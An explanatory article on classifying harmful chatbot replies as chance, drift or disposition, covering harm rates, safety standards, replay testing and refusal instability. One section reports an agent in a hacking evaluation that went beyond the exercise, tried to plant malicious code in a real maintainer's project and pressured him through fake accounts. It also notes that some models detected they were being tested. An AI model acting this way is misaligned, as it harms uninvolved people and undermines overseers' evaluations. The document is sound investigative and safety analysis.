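# Random error, drift or disposition: how harmful chatbot incidents are classified

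## What does it mean to call a harmful reply random, drifting or dispositional?

A chatbot incident is an event in which a chatbot's replies harmed someone, or allegedly did so, for example by encouraging self-harm, endorsing a delusion or abusing the user. Companies have explained such replies differently. In 2024, after Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, Google said that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", as reported in CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post of February 2023, blamed very long sessions, which "can confuse the underlying chat model" in the Bing search engine. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), changes to training made an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, too eager to please.

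Google's explanation is chance, Microsoft's is a decline over a long conversation, and OpenAI's is a tendency produced by training. How a chatbot produces replies determines what would make any of these explanations true of a particular reply.

### From context to reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In an ordinary chatbot, the weights stay fixed once training ends. The model's input, called the context, changes from one reply to the next. It includes the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), any stored memory about the user, and the conversation so far. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every possible next token, and many tokens are fragments of words). The software then picks one word at random according to those probabilities, a step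 called sampling, adds it to the context and runs the model again. A reply of two hundred words usually takes somewhat more than two hundred such draws.

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness sampling allows. The model gives each candidate word *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the probability of that word is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature and the sum runs over all the candidates. Take a case with only two candidates, in which the acceptable word scores four points more than the harmful one. At *T* = 1 the harmful word comes up about 1.8% of the time. At *T* = 0.5 the figure is about 0.03%, and at *T* = 2 about 12%. As *T* falls towards zero the top-scoring word wins every time and the randomness all but disappears. That helps only if the top-scoring word is the acceptable one. Where the harmful word has the higher score, a lower temperature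 makes the harm more certain.

A chatbot draws each word at random, with probabilities that depend on the words before it, so one unlikely word near the start can change the direction of the whole reply. A reply that opens with "Yes", for example, will probably go on agreeing. A harmful reply can therefore be coherent from beginning to end and still be the result of chance.

The scores come from training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model responds and what it declines to do. In OpenAI's description of its process, developers first fine-tune the pre-trained model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. They then have it respond to prompts, rate the responses with a set of "reward signals", and update the model so that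 higher-rated responses become more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour. Post-training makes an unwanted sentence less probable in the contexts it covers, and sometimes more probable in contexts nobody thought to check, but it adds no explicit rule forbidding the sentence.

A conversation does not change the model's weights. A chatbot that behaves worse at the hundredth message than at the first is running the same model on a different context. A new conversation starts without that context unless stored memory carries some of it over.

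### One number, three claims

The three explanations become easier to compare once they refer to the same quantity. Call it the harm rate: the probability that a given model replies harmfully to one fixed context. In symbols, for a context *c*,

*h*(*c*) = Σ *p*(*r* | *c*), summed over all harmful replies *r*

where *p*(*r* | *c*) is the product of the probabilities of the successive words in *r*. The harm rate depends on the version of the model and on the temperature. It also depends on somebody's judgement about which replies count as harmful, and people can disagree about that. No one can add up the sum directly, since the possible replies are far too many, but an investigator can estimate it by replay, which means running the same model many times on the recorded context and counting.

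A random failure is a harmful reply in a context where the harm rate is very low, so a repeat would almost always produce a harmless reply. Drift is a rise in the harm rate *h*(*c*ₙ) as *n* increases, where *c*ₙ is the context after *n* turns of a conversation (a turn is one message, from the user or the chatbot). A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of context. It raises the harm rate across many contexts that have something in common, though the harmful response may occur only some of the time.

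These claims differ in scope, so they can be true together. Suppose a user suspects his neighbour of poisoning him and talks to a chatbot about it for sixty turns. The chance that the chatbot endorses the suspicion is 1 in 10,000 at the second turn and 1 in 5 at the sixtieth. An endorsement at the second turn is a random failure, but one at the sixtieth is not, even though the user would have received a better answer four times out of five. The rise in that chance is drift, and it may well result from a disposition, such as a tendency to go along with whatever belief fills the context. The term "drift" describes how the harm rate changes but does not by itself explain the change.

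The definition gives no natural threshold for "very low," and the choice of threshold matters more for a tool with hundreds of millions of users than for one with a hundred. Safety engineers have long had to set such thresholds by convention, and they draw their own distinction between random failures and other failures.

### The engineers' distinction

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for functional safety, covers electronic control systems that people rely on to prevent accidents. It has only two classes of failure, and Ladkin (2018) quotes both definitions in *Systematic and random error in systems*. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time because the hardware has degraded. Components wear at different rates, so equipment with many parts fails at predictable rates but at unpredictable times. A systematic failure is related "in a deterministic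 way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it. Ordinary repair usually leaves the cause in place, and an engineer can reproduce the failure by simulating that cause.

Engineers manage random and systematic failures differently. For random failures, they set limits on the failure rate. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. For a safety function that operates only on demand, the lowest level allows a dangerous failure in up to one demand in ten, while the highest requires fewer than one in ten thousand. Redundancy reduces the rate of random failures. If two independent valves each fail once in a hundred demands, both fail together about once in ten thousand. But redundancy does little against a design error. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Failures and Failure Classification* that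 a systematic fault copied into several channels will make them all fail at once under similar triggering conditions.

In this scheme every software failure is systematic. Software does not wear out, as *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) notes, and a program in the same state gives the same output for the same input. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives this determinism as the reason existing safety standards set no numerical failure targets for software. According to Ladkin's *What do we know about software reliability* (2020), the omission of these targets from IEC 61508 is deliberate and still controversial.

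Statistics can be used to study software failures. A program that fails on some input will always fail on that input, but if the inputs arrive at random, so do the failures. The chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* makes this argument against colleagues who infer from the word "systematic" that statistics don't apply. Engineers already use the idea for machine learning. The safety analysis in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats an image detector's failures as random events with a constant probability, although the detector is deterministic.

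A harmful chatbot reply is hard to classify as a random or a systematic failure because replies are sampled. According to ISO/TR 12489, quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a systematic failure occurs with a probability of 1 when its conditions are met. But a chatbot can receive the same context a thousand times and reply harmfully only three times. The failure has a rate, as valve failures do, but replacing the server would not fix it, because no part has degraded. As with a software bug, someone has to change the design, in this case the weights, the instructions or the sampling. In IEC 61508, "random" does not have its statistical meaning; Ladkin remarks that it "means that your kit breaks." Read literally, the standard therefore classes the harmful reply as systematic, since that class covers every failure not caused by degraded hardware.

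A chatbot's reply can also be treated as deterministic if the seed counts as an input that happens to be random. The seed is the starting value of the generator from which computers usually draw their random numbers, and the same seed, context and arithmetic produce the same reply. This does little to explain to a person why a chatbot told her to stop eating, because neither she nor the company chose the seed with any purpose. The harm rate is an average over seeds, so it doesn't depend on any particular one.

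Safety specialists disagree about whether to treat the errors of such systems as random or systematic. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020), who work for Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, argue that machine-learning models are statistical and make errors with some probability, so an assessor should count those errors towards the system's allowance for dangerous random failures. They have classifiers in mind, where the randomness comes from the training sample and the incoming data rather than from sampling replies. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, writes that methods that assume random failures are "not conducive to uncovering the systemic design issues" behind software failures. She thinks they suit machine learning even less because of its scale and seemingly non-deterministic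 behaviour. A survey of medical applications, *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021), also classes biased training data as a systematic error, like an ordinary bug.

Both sides seem to be partly right about chatbots. A harm rate exists and replay can estimate it, as Braband and Schäbe would expect. But the rate doesn't identify the cause of the harm, which is Khlaaf's complaint, and it applies to only one context. The image detector's output depends only on the current image, whereas a chatbot's context includes every earlier turn, so an engineer cannot simply assume that the failure probability stays constant through a conversation. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the standard's third edition, and the IEC lists a clarification of its scope on artificial intelligence among the changes. In *Functional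 Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) considers how to verify machine-learning components for safety-critical use an open question.

### Dispositions that show only sometimes

Philosophers who work on dispositions give good reasons to think that an act can be both random and in character. In everyday speech, though, calling an act "random" usually means that it wasn't in character.

The standard example of a disposition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is the fragility of a glass. On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to break when struck if it would break if struck. But a glass in packing material would survive the blow, and most people think it is still fragile. The packing masks the disposition without removing it. To deal with such cases, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that an object is disposed to respond in a certain way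 to a certain condition if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the specific situations that meet the condition. Dispositions then come in degrees, so one glass can be more fragile than another, and a fragile glass doesn't have to break every time it is struck.

This account applies naturally to chatbots. Suppose the condition is that a user announces a plan to stop taking prescribed medication. The specific situations are all the possible combinations of wording, preceding conversation and random sampling draws. A model has a disposition to approve of such plans if it would approve in enough of these situations. The standard objection to Manley and Wasserman also applies, which is that there are endlessly many situations and the account gives no obvious way to weigh them against each other. Two teams that write different test conversations can arrive at different strengths for the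 same disposition even if neither makes an arithmetical error.

Masking also has a counterpart in chatbots. An output filter or a warning in the system prompt may keep the harm rate down without changing the weights. OpenAI first changed the system prompt in April 2025 and then began returning to an earlier model. Only the second step took the retrained weights out of use.

On the propensity view of probability, a probability is itself a kind of disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1910 that a die has a certain "would-be", a property "quite analogous to any habit that a man might have". Its one-in-three chance of landing on a number divisible by three is a fact about the die, even though any single throw may land on another number. Karl Popper, who developed the view in the 1950s, attributed the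 propensity to the whole arrangement of die, box and throw. Applied to chatbots, Peirce's version suggests that the *model* has a harmful disposition. On Popper's version, the disposition belongs to the model together with its temperature, its instructions and the rest of the product, and a company could remove it by changing any of these.

A second disagreement concerns what a small probability measures. On a single-case theory, a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 means that the model has a weak tendency to reply harmfully on a particular occasion, while on a long-run theory the same rate means that it has a strong tendency to produce about one harmful reply per thousand repetitions. A user who wants to know whether her own conversation was bad luck will find the first reading more natural, and a regulator looking at a month of traffic will prefer the second.

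A reply can be both random and dispositional. For example, a model might have a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 when a user mentions a plan to fast for a month, and 1 in 10 million in other conversations about food. Each harmful reply about fasting would be a random failure, because a repeat would go well 999 times out of 1,000. It would also reflect a disposition if the ten-thousandfold difference in harm rates was stable and came from training. A very low harm rate in a context rules out only a strong disposition there.

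In a thin sense, every sampled reply reflects a disposition, because training set all the probabilities. Calling a harmful reply dispositional is therefore informative only if it implies that the harm rate is raised in other contexts of the same kind, including ones nobody has tried yet, or that a particular feature of the training raised it. Otherwise, "the model did it because it was disposed to" can be as empty as an explanation that critics of propensities have long mocked, in which a doctor in Molière says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

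### Causes outside the three labels

Some harmful replies have a cause that none of the three descriptions captures. An employee may edit the system prompt, for example, and raise the harm rate overnight in both short and long conversations without changing the weights. Faults elsewhere in the product can do similar damage, such as loading another user's stored memory or cutting the safety instructions from an overlong context. The model then replies as it normally would, but to input that nobody intended it to receive.

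Users can also deliberately try to defeat the safeguards, which is called jailbreaking. Somebody who spends an hour on a prompt that extracts forbidden instructions may reach a context with a harm rate close to 1, while the rate in ordinary conversations stays close to zero. This shows that the model's limits fail under a certain kind of pressure, but it is poor evidence of what the model does with people who apply none. Pressure can be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. In an earlier post about Bing, Microsoft reported that in sessions of fifteen or more questions the chatbot could "become repetitive or be prompted/provoked" into unhelpful replies. That wording doesn't make clear how much of the trouble came from the length of the session and how much from what the user typed.

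## How can an investigator tell the three apart?

An incident transcript contains only one reply to each context, which is too few to estimate a probability. An investigator therefore has to estimate the harm rate by replay.

### The replay test

To restore the context, the investigator needs the exact version of the model, the temperature, the system prompt in use that day, whatever the product had stored about the user, and the transcript up to the user's last message before the harmful reply. If a filter screened replies before the user saw them, the investigator needs the filter too, or will be testing the model rather than the product. The model then answers the same last message several hundred times with fresh random draws, and a person or another model marks each reply as harmful or harmless.

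If *k* of *n* replies are harmful, the estimated harm rate is *k*/*n*. With 40 harmful replies in 200, the estimate is 20%, and the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of rates compatible with the count) runs from about 15% to 26%. When none of the *n* replies is harmful, rates up to about 3/*n* remain plausible, so the harm rate could still be 1.5% after 200 harmless replies. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 replies, all of them harmless. A handful of replays can mislead in either direction, because the same model may refuse a request in one sample and grant it in the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has released optstop, a tool that keeps sampling where an estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough.

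The investigator should leave the original reply out when estimating the rate of harmful replies. They picked this context because it ended badly, and among hundreds of millions of conversations some will end badly by chance. Adding the original reply to twenty harmless replays would give an estimate of nearly 5%, even if the true rate were one in a million.

The investigator also has to decide where in the conversation to restart. In the earlier example, a user comes to believe that his neighbour is poisoning him. If the chatbot endorses this belief at turn 60, the context already contains 29 sampled replies. One of these, at turn 20, may have been an unlucky remark that the neighbour's behaviour did sound suspicious, and the rest may have followed from it. Replaying the last turn would then give a high harm rate, while restarting just before turn 20 would give a low one. Both results would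 be correct, because the remark was unlikely but made the endorsement likely. After an early restart, however, the user's recorded messages no longer fit the new replies, so somebody has to play the user. This is usually another model, and the result depends partly on how well it plays the part.

### Changing one thing at a time

The harm rate of the recorded context shows whether the reply was a random failure. To test for drift or a disposition, the investigator changes one feature of the context, keeps everything else the same, and replays it. The invented counts below show what such a series could look like for the poisoning conversation.

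| Context replayed | Harmful replies out of 200 | What the count suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The recorded conversation | 40 | Not a random failure |
| The last message alone | 0 | The message is not enough to cause the harm |
| The first 30 turns, then the last message | 12 | The harm rate rises with the conversation: drift |
| 58 turns about gardening, then the last message | 1 | Length alone does not explain the rise |
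| The recorded conversation, with the user doubting that anyone is poisoning him | 3 | The stated belief matters: sycophancy |
| An equally long conversation in which the user believes that colleagues open his post | 36 | The tendency extends to other topics: disposition |
| The recorded conversation, on the previous version of the model | 5 | A change between the versions raised the harm rate |

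On these counts, the harm would result from both drift and a disposition. If the gardening conversation raised the harm rate as much as the recorded one did, the likely cause would be the length of the conversation, perhaps because the model loses track of its instructions. A rate of 20% at every length would mean a disposition without drift. If every variant produced only one or two harmful replies, the incident was probably random error, although 200 replays could not exclude a weak disposition.

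Keeping the last message fixed makes the length comparison fair. In a real conversation the user's messages usually become more extreme over time, so a chart of harm against turn number mixes the effect of the accumulated context with the effect of the latest message. But the fixed message has to make sense on its own. "So you agree with me about him?" is a different question when nothing comes before it, so the investigator may have to rewrite it slightly and use the rewritten version at every length.

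Comparing model versions gives the most direct evidence about training, but it is also the easiest comparison to get wrong, because companies often change the system prompt, the memory feature and the filters when they release a new version. An investigator can attribute a difference to the weights only if both versions run with the same instructions and settings. Even then, the comparison shows that something in the retraining mattered, but not which part.

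An investigator who tries many variants is likely to find some difference by chance. If twenty features have no effect and each is tested independently with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. To guard against this, the investigator can settle on a hypothesis and then write new contexts to test it. A claim about a disposition needs such a test anyway, because it covers contexts that nobody has tried.

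### A harm rate that looks like noise

A company looking at its own traffic has a different problem from the investigator of one incident. It has a single reply from each of a very large number of contexts. Suppose that in 99% of those contexts the harm rate is 0.1% and in the remaining 1% it is 50%. The overall rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599

or about 0.6%. A manager who sees six harmful replies in a thousand could easily put them down to the randomness of sampling. Yet the 1% of contexts contributes 0.005 of the 0.00599, which is about 83% of the harm. In those contexts a user has an even chance of a harmful reply.

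Statisticians separate the two situations by splitting the variance. Let *Y* be 1 if a reply is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let *h* be the harm rate of the context it came from. Then

Var(*Y*) = E[*h*(1 − *h*)] + Var(*h*)

where E stands for the average over contexts. The first term is the variance within contexts, meaning the scatter that remains when the model answers the same context again and again. The second is the variance between contexts, which is zero if every context has the same harm rate. In the example the total is about 0.0060, of which 0.0035 lies within contexts and 0.0025 between them, so roughly 41% of the variance comes from differences between contexts.

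The total cannot show whether all contexts are equally risky or harm is concentrated in bad ones, because for a yes/no outcome it depends only on the overall rate. It would be the same if every context had a harm rate of 0.599%. A log with one reply per context cannot show this either, however long it is, unless someone already knows how to sort the contexts into groups. Sampling each context a second time would reveal the difference. If all contexts were alike, a context that had just produced a harmful reply would produce another 0.6% of the time when repeated. In the example it would do so about 42% of the time, because most harmful replies come from the bad contexts. A company can therefore learn a good deal by replaying each conversation that ended in harm just once or twice.

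Variance within contexts can include foreseeable harm. In the example, about 72% of it arises in the bad 1% of contexts, where each reply has an even chance of being harmful. Variance between contexts can have several causes. It would appear whether harm was concentrated in long conversations, conversations about medication or conversations held after an employee broke the system prompt, so the analyst has to group the contexts by length, topic or date to see which grouping accounts for the difference. AISI has published HiBayES, a statistical framework for test results with this kind of layered structure.

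An investigator needs a large sample to find the bad contexts. A test suite of 300 contexts drawn at random from the traffic would miss the bad 1% about one time in twenty, and would usually include only two to four bad contexts.

### Errors as bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a related split to examine whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. The researchers did the work in the summer of 2025 in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

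The method starts from a standard identity,

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by error, with both summed over all the questions in a set. The score runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when its mistakes are entirely inconsistent. Statisticians classically apply this identity by retraining a model many times and measuring the scatter between the resulting models. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and sampled it repeatedly, usually at least 30 times per question, so their experiments are a form of replay.

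They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all of which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The tasks included two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA (science) and MMLU (general knowledge), and SWE-Bench, in which models fix bugs in real software and unit tests check the fixes. The models also answered questions about AI risk, such as how they would respond to being disconnected, both in multiple-choice form and without answer options. They also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function.

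Their most robust finding is that, on every task, the models were more incoherent on questions that drew longer reasoning. Harder questions draw longer reasoning, so they also split the samples for each question at the median length. The longer half was markedly more incoherent, with about the same accuracy. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample.

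The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as models got larger. In an older survey, which the paper includes, people similarly judged more intelligent entities, from animals to companies, to be less coherent. A larger reasoning budget lowered incoherence slightly for all the models except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers lowered it more reliably. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and bias did not change. The group concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

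Critics objected to the word "incoherence" because a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent, while a superb model whose few remaining errors are scattered would count as incoherent. Some thought the conclusions about very advanced AI went far beyond the experiments, since companies are training models specifically to stay on course through long tasks. Critics also questioned the length result. A long chain of reasoning can make more answer options look plausible than a short one can, so the greater scatter might come from the questions and have little to do with the models.

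Hägele and colleagues agreed that the term had caused confusion, that they had written their blog post too hastily, and that some of its wording overstated the implications. In the revised post, they write of "error incoherence", explain that it concerns the make-up of the errors and not their frequency, and call the relationship with intelligence inconsistent. They stood by the length finding and the view that it matters whether a model's mistakes repeat. Standing by the correlation itself seems reasonable, since the critics did not dispute it. The objection about plausible answer options is still a good one, because the comparison at the median length does not rule it out.

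The finding and the dispute have little bearing on drift in a chatbot. The experiments varied the length of the reasoning behind an answer, not the number of turns in a conversation, and the share of the error due to variance rose. A model could become more incoherent in this sense while its error rate stayed flat, as roughly happened in the comparison at the median length. Researchers who study long conversations similarly separate a model's aptitude from its unreliability, but they look at changes across turns.

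### Why the incoherence score misreads rare harm

When a chatbot rarely causes harm, investigators can't take a high incoherence score to mean that an incident was bad luck, and a few lines of algebra show why.

Score each reply 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not, and let the target be 0. If the harm rate is *h*, the average score is also *h*. Under squared error the pieces are

error = *h*, bias² = *h*², variance = *h*(1 − *h*)

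and so

incoherence = *h*(1 − *h*) / *h* = 1 − *h*

The score is one minus the harm rate, so a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 gives an incoherence of 99.9%, whatever caused the harm. The model in the earlier fasting example would score as almost pure variance, even though its tendency is stable and came from training.

Pooling many contexts helps only a little. The incoherence score then equals one minus the chance that a context that has produced a harmful reply will produce another when it is run again, or about 58% in the example of the 99% and the 1%. If the harm rates were lower, at 5% in the bad 1% of contexts and one in a million in the rest, the bad contexts would account for 99.8% of the harm, but the score would be 95%. An analyst who took that score to mean that the harm was random would overlook a problem concentrated in one context in a hundred.

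How far this affects the published results depends on the measure of error. Hägele and colleagues mainly use one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of expressing how far one probability distribution lies from another. With *y* as the correct answer, *f* as the probabilities the model assigns to the options in one sample, and *f̄* as their average (a geometric mean, rescaled to add up to one),

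error = KL(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + E[KL(*f̄* ‖ *f*)]

where the first term plays the part of bias² and the second that of variance. This works because the group asked the frontier models for a probability for each option. It does not carry over to a plain yes or no, since a single harmful reply would put a probability of zero on the right answer and make the error infinite. The formula 1 − *h* therefore doesn't describe the paper's headline numbers.

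The SWE-Bench measure is squared error over unit tests that a program either passes or fails, so for a single test the score is one minus the failure rate. To check the multiple-choice results, the group also used the Brier score, which is squared error on probabilities, and a 0/1 error. Both showed the same broad patterns. A 0/1 version that takes the most frequent answer as the model's average would be even less suitable for rare harm. At any harm rate below one half, the most frequent answer is harmless, so the bias is zero and all the error counts as variance.

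A more general drawback of squared error is that it compares the model with the same perfect target in every context, whereas a claim about a disposition compares the model's harm rate in one kind of context with its rate in others. Hägele and colleagues also note that their tasks probably involved no serious flaw in the training objective, and they expect bias to dominate where the objective is wrong. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, in which users' approval was one of the reward signals, suggests that a chatbot's tendency to please users may be such a case.

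### Replaying a real incident

The fullest published replay of an incident involves an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by issuing commands to software and reading the results. In July 2026 AISI was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, in an exercise with internet access. The model went outside the exercise and tried to plant malicious code in a real person's software project, using fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs of the evaluation.

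*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes AISI's attempt to find the cause. Long tasks overflow an agent's context, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The investigators generated such a summary from the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code, and let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. Another model, without internet access, made up realistic results for its commands. The investigators varied only the evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, adding between 0 and 16 clarifications to the summary in steps of two. They ran 25 samples at each of the nine levels, for a total of 225 runs per model.

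Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples, even with all 16 clarifications. That result is compatible with a true rate as low as about 86%, but not with a random failure. When the investigators also added a section with instructions not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 31%.

Comparing these figures with the nine runs out of 43 shows why the restart point matters. The model usually stayed within bounds when started from the beginning, but it practically always attacked when started from just before the attack. Although the first count covers any unsanctioned action and the second covers persistence in a particular attack, someone who had only the first would think the incident less likely than someone who had only the second.

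The investigators also tested for something like drift. In the runs with 16 clarifications, they interrupted Mythos 5 after each turn and asked about the maintainer. As the task went on, it stated more often that the maintainer was simulated, although no evidence supported this. To test for a disposition, they needed other contexts, so they built 100 new scenarios in which a model faced a security exercise and could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Two of the eight models tested never did, and the others ranged from 0.3% to 32%. The original incident was evidently an instance of a tendency that varies widely between models.

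Asking the model was a poor substitute for running it. With about four clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 already answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour when it resumed the task did not change. Users and journalists who ask a chatbot why it said something terrible, or whether it would say it again, should expect the same mismatch between its answers and its behaviour.

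The method has weaknesses that would also affect a chatbot replay. The investigators worked from a summary and had edited out phrases that wrongly described real people as simulated, so they measured harm rates only in contexts close to the original. Some models also recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the incident replays because it so often reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. Newer Anthropic models attacked less in the 100 scenarios but suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, and the investigators could not say how much of the improvement was real. Chatbot replays have an advantage here because a recorded conversation with a real user looks real, though this advantage shrinks once another model has to play the user.

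### What defeats replay

Most chatbots run on models whose weights only the company holds. Once the company retires a version, outside investigators can no longer replay anything on it, and if the company deletes the weights, nobody can. The product's name doesn't identify the version, because one name can cover several, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. Replays on a surviving version measure only that version's harm rate. They can support a claim about a disposition that several versions share, but a low rate on the replacement proves nothing about the model the user talked to. Models with published weights mostly avoid this problem, provided someone recorded which file and settings the product used.

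Missing memory is harder to notice. A transcript can look complete even though the model's context also included notes from months of earlier conversations, such as a line saying that the user is a chemist or prefers not to hear objections. If the product has since updated those notes or the user has deleted them, a replay won't reproduce the original context. An investigator can replay the conversation with a range of plausible notes and measure how much the harm rate changes. If it barely changes, the missing notes matter little. If it ranges from 1% to 40%, the investigator can only report that range, and whether the reply was a random failure remains unresolved.

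Then there are the judges. Replay produces thousands of replies, so another model usually does the marking, as one did in AISI's investigation. When harm is rare, even a good judge can ruin the estimate. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag about 1.1% of all replies, eleven times the true rate, and more than nine in ten of its flags will be false. If *q* is the share flagged, *s* the share of harmful replies the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless ones it flags, the corrected estimate is

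*h* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

but the correction is only as good as the values of *s* and *f*, which somebody has to measure on replies that people have marked. AISI has published a statistical framework for checking the reliability of judge models alongside the results they produce.

A judge's errors can also look like the effects being tested. If the judge becomes more suspicious as transcripts grow longer, a constant harm rate will look like drift. A judge that shares the chatbot's leaning, as one trained in a similar way might, will tend to pass the agreeable replies that the investigator is looking for. Human reviewers also have trouble with these replies, because they may disagree about whether "I can see why that frightened you" comforts a man who fears his neighbour or confirms his fear. Rereading helps most with false alarms. In 10,000 replays at the rates above, a person can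 read the roughly 109 flagged replies in an afternoon and pick out the nine that are truly harmful, but will miss the tenth, which is among the 9,891 that the judge didn't flag.

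## How much harm can chance explain?

The message that Google put down to chance appeared in November 2024. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework on the problems of ageing adults, with his sister beside him. Gemini replied with a message addressed to him personally, which called him "a waste of time and resources" and ended, CBS News reported, with "Please die. Please." Google called the reply non-sensical and a violation of company policy, and said it had "taken action to prevent similar outputs". The siblings thought "non-sensical" was too mild. Reddy's sister said such a message could push someone who was alone and considering self-harm "over the edge".

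The word is also inaccurate, because the message is grammatical and stays on topic. But this isn't evidence against chance, since a random failure can be just as coherent.

Google ran the model, so it could have tested its explanation by replaying the conversation. Chance would have been a good explanation if tens of thousands of replays had produced no comparable message, whereas one such message in every fifty replays would have suggested that something in the conversation prompted it. Google would also have needed to try similar conversations. Reddy had been asking how to prevent elder abuse, and a model that has just written about people who treat the old as a burden may be more likely than usual to produce abuse of that kind. Google's statement to CBS News gave no figures for replays or for similar conversations.

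Reddy's experience is weaker evidence. In CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI*, he said that he had used the chatbot several times before without trouble. But five trouble-free conversations, for example, are compatible with a harm rate as high as 45% per conversation, and his earlier conversations were different from the harmful one. A lack of similar complaints from other users would be better evidence about the average harm rate, though the rate could still be high in one kind of context when the average is low.

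### How often a second try changes the answer

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how much chance affects whether a model refuses by repeatedly sending the same harmful requests to the same models. The 876 requests came from two standard test collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. The four models all had published weights and were small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) and five random seeds, which produced 70,080 replies in all. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

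Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one label across the 20 settings.

| Model | Label changed, temperature 0 (5 replies) | Label changed, temperature 1 (5 replies) | Label changed, all settings (20 replies) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

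The last column is higher partly because twenty replies are more likely than five to include one with a different label. Many of the changes were also small, between a refusal and a hedged answer. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with a changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

Some of the label changes came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1 and so could label the same reply differently from one run to the next. Larsen found 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 had given five identical replies at temperature zero, and the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of them. At least nine of that model's 81 label changes at temperature zero were therefore judge noise. The true number is probably higher, because this check detects judge noise only when all five replies are identical. For Llama, the same check found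 one case in 643. A second judge, used on two of the models, agreed with the first on 89.1% of replies. Counting only the replies on which both agreed lowered the share of requests with a changed label from 26.8% to 17.5%, but it also removed some borderline replies that really did vary.

Larsen's figures on retrying suggest that the variation was concentrated in a minority of requests. Models complied fully at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, or 13%. Among those, the median expected number of tries needed to get full compliance was only two, which corresponds to a compliance rate of about one half, far too high for a rare random failure. Twenty replies are too few to rule out rarer failures, because a request that was refused all twenty times could still have a harm rate of up to 14%.

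The clearest difference was between topics. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies to a request shared a label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable, and about 1% of the replies to them differed from the majority label. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm and much vaguer guidance on copyright.

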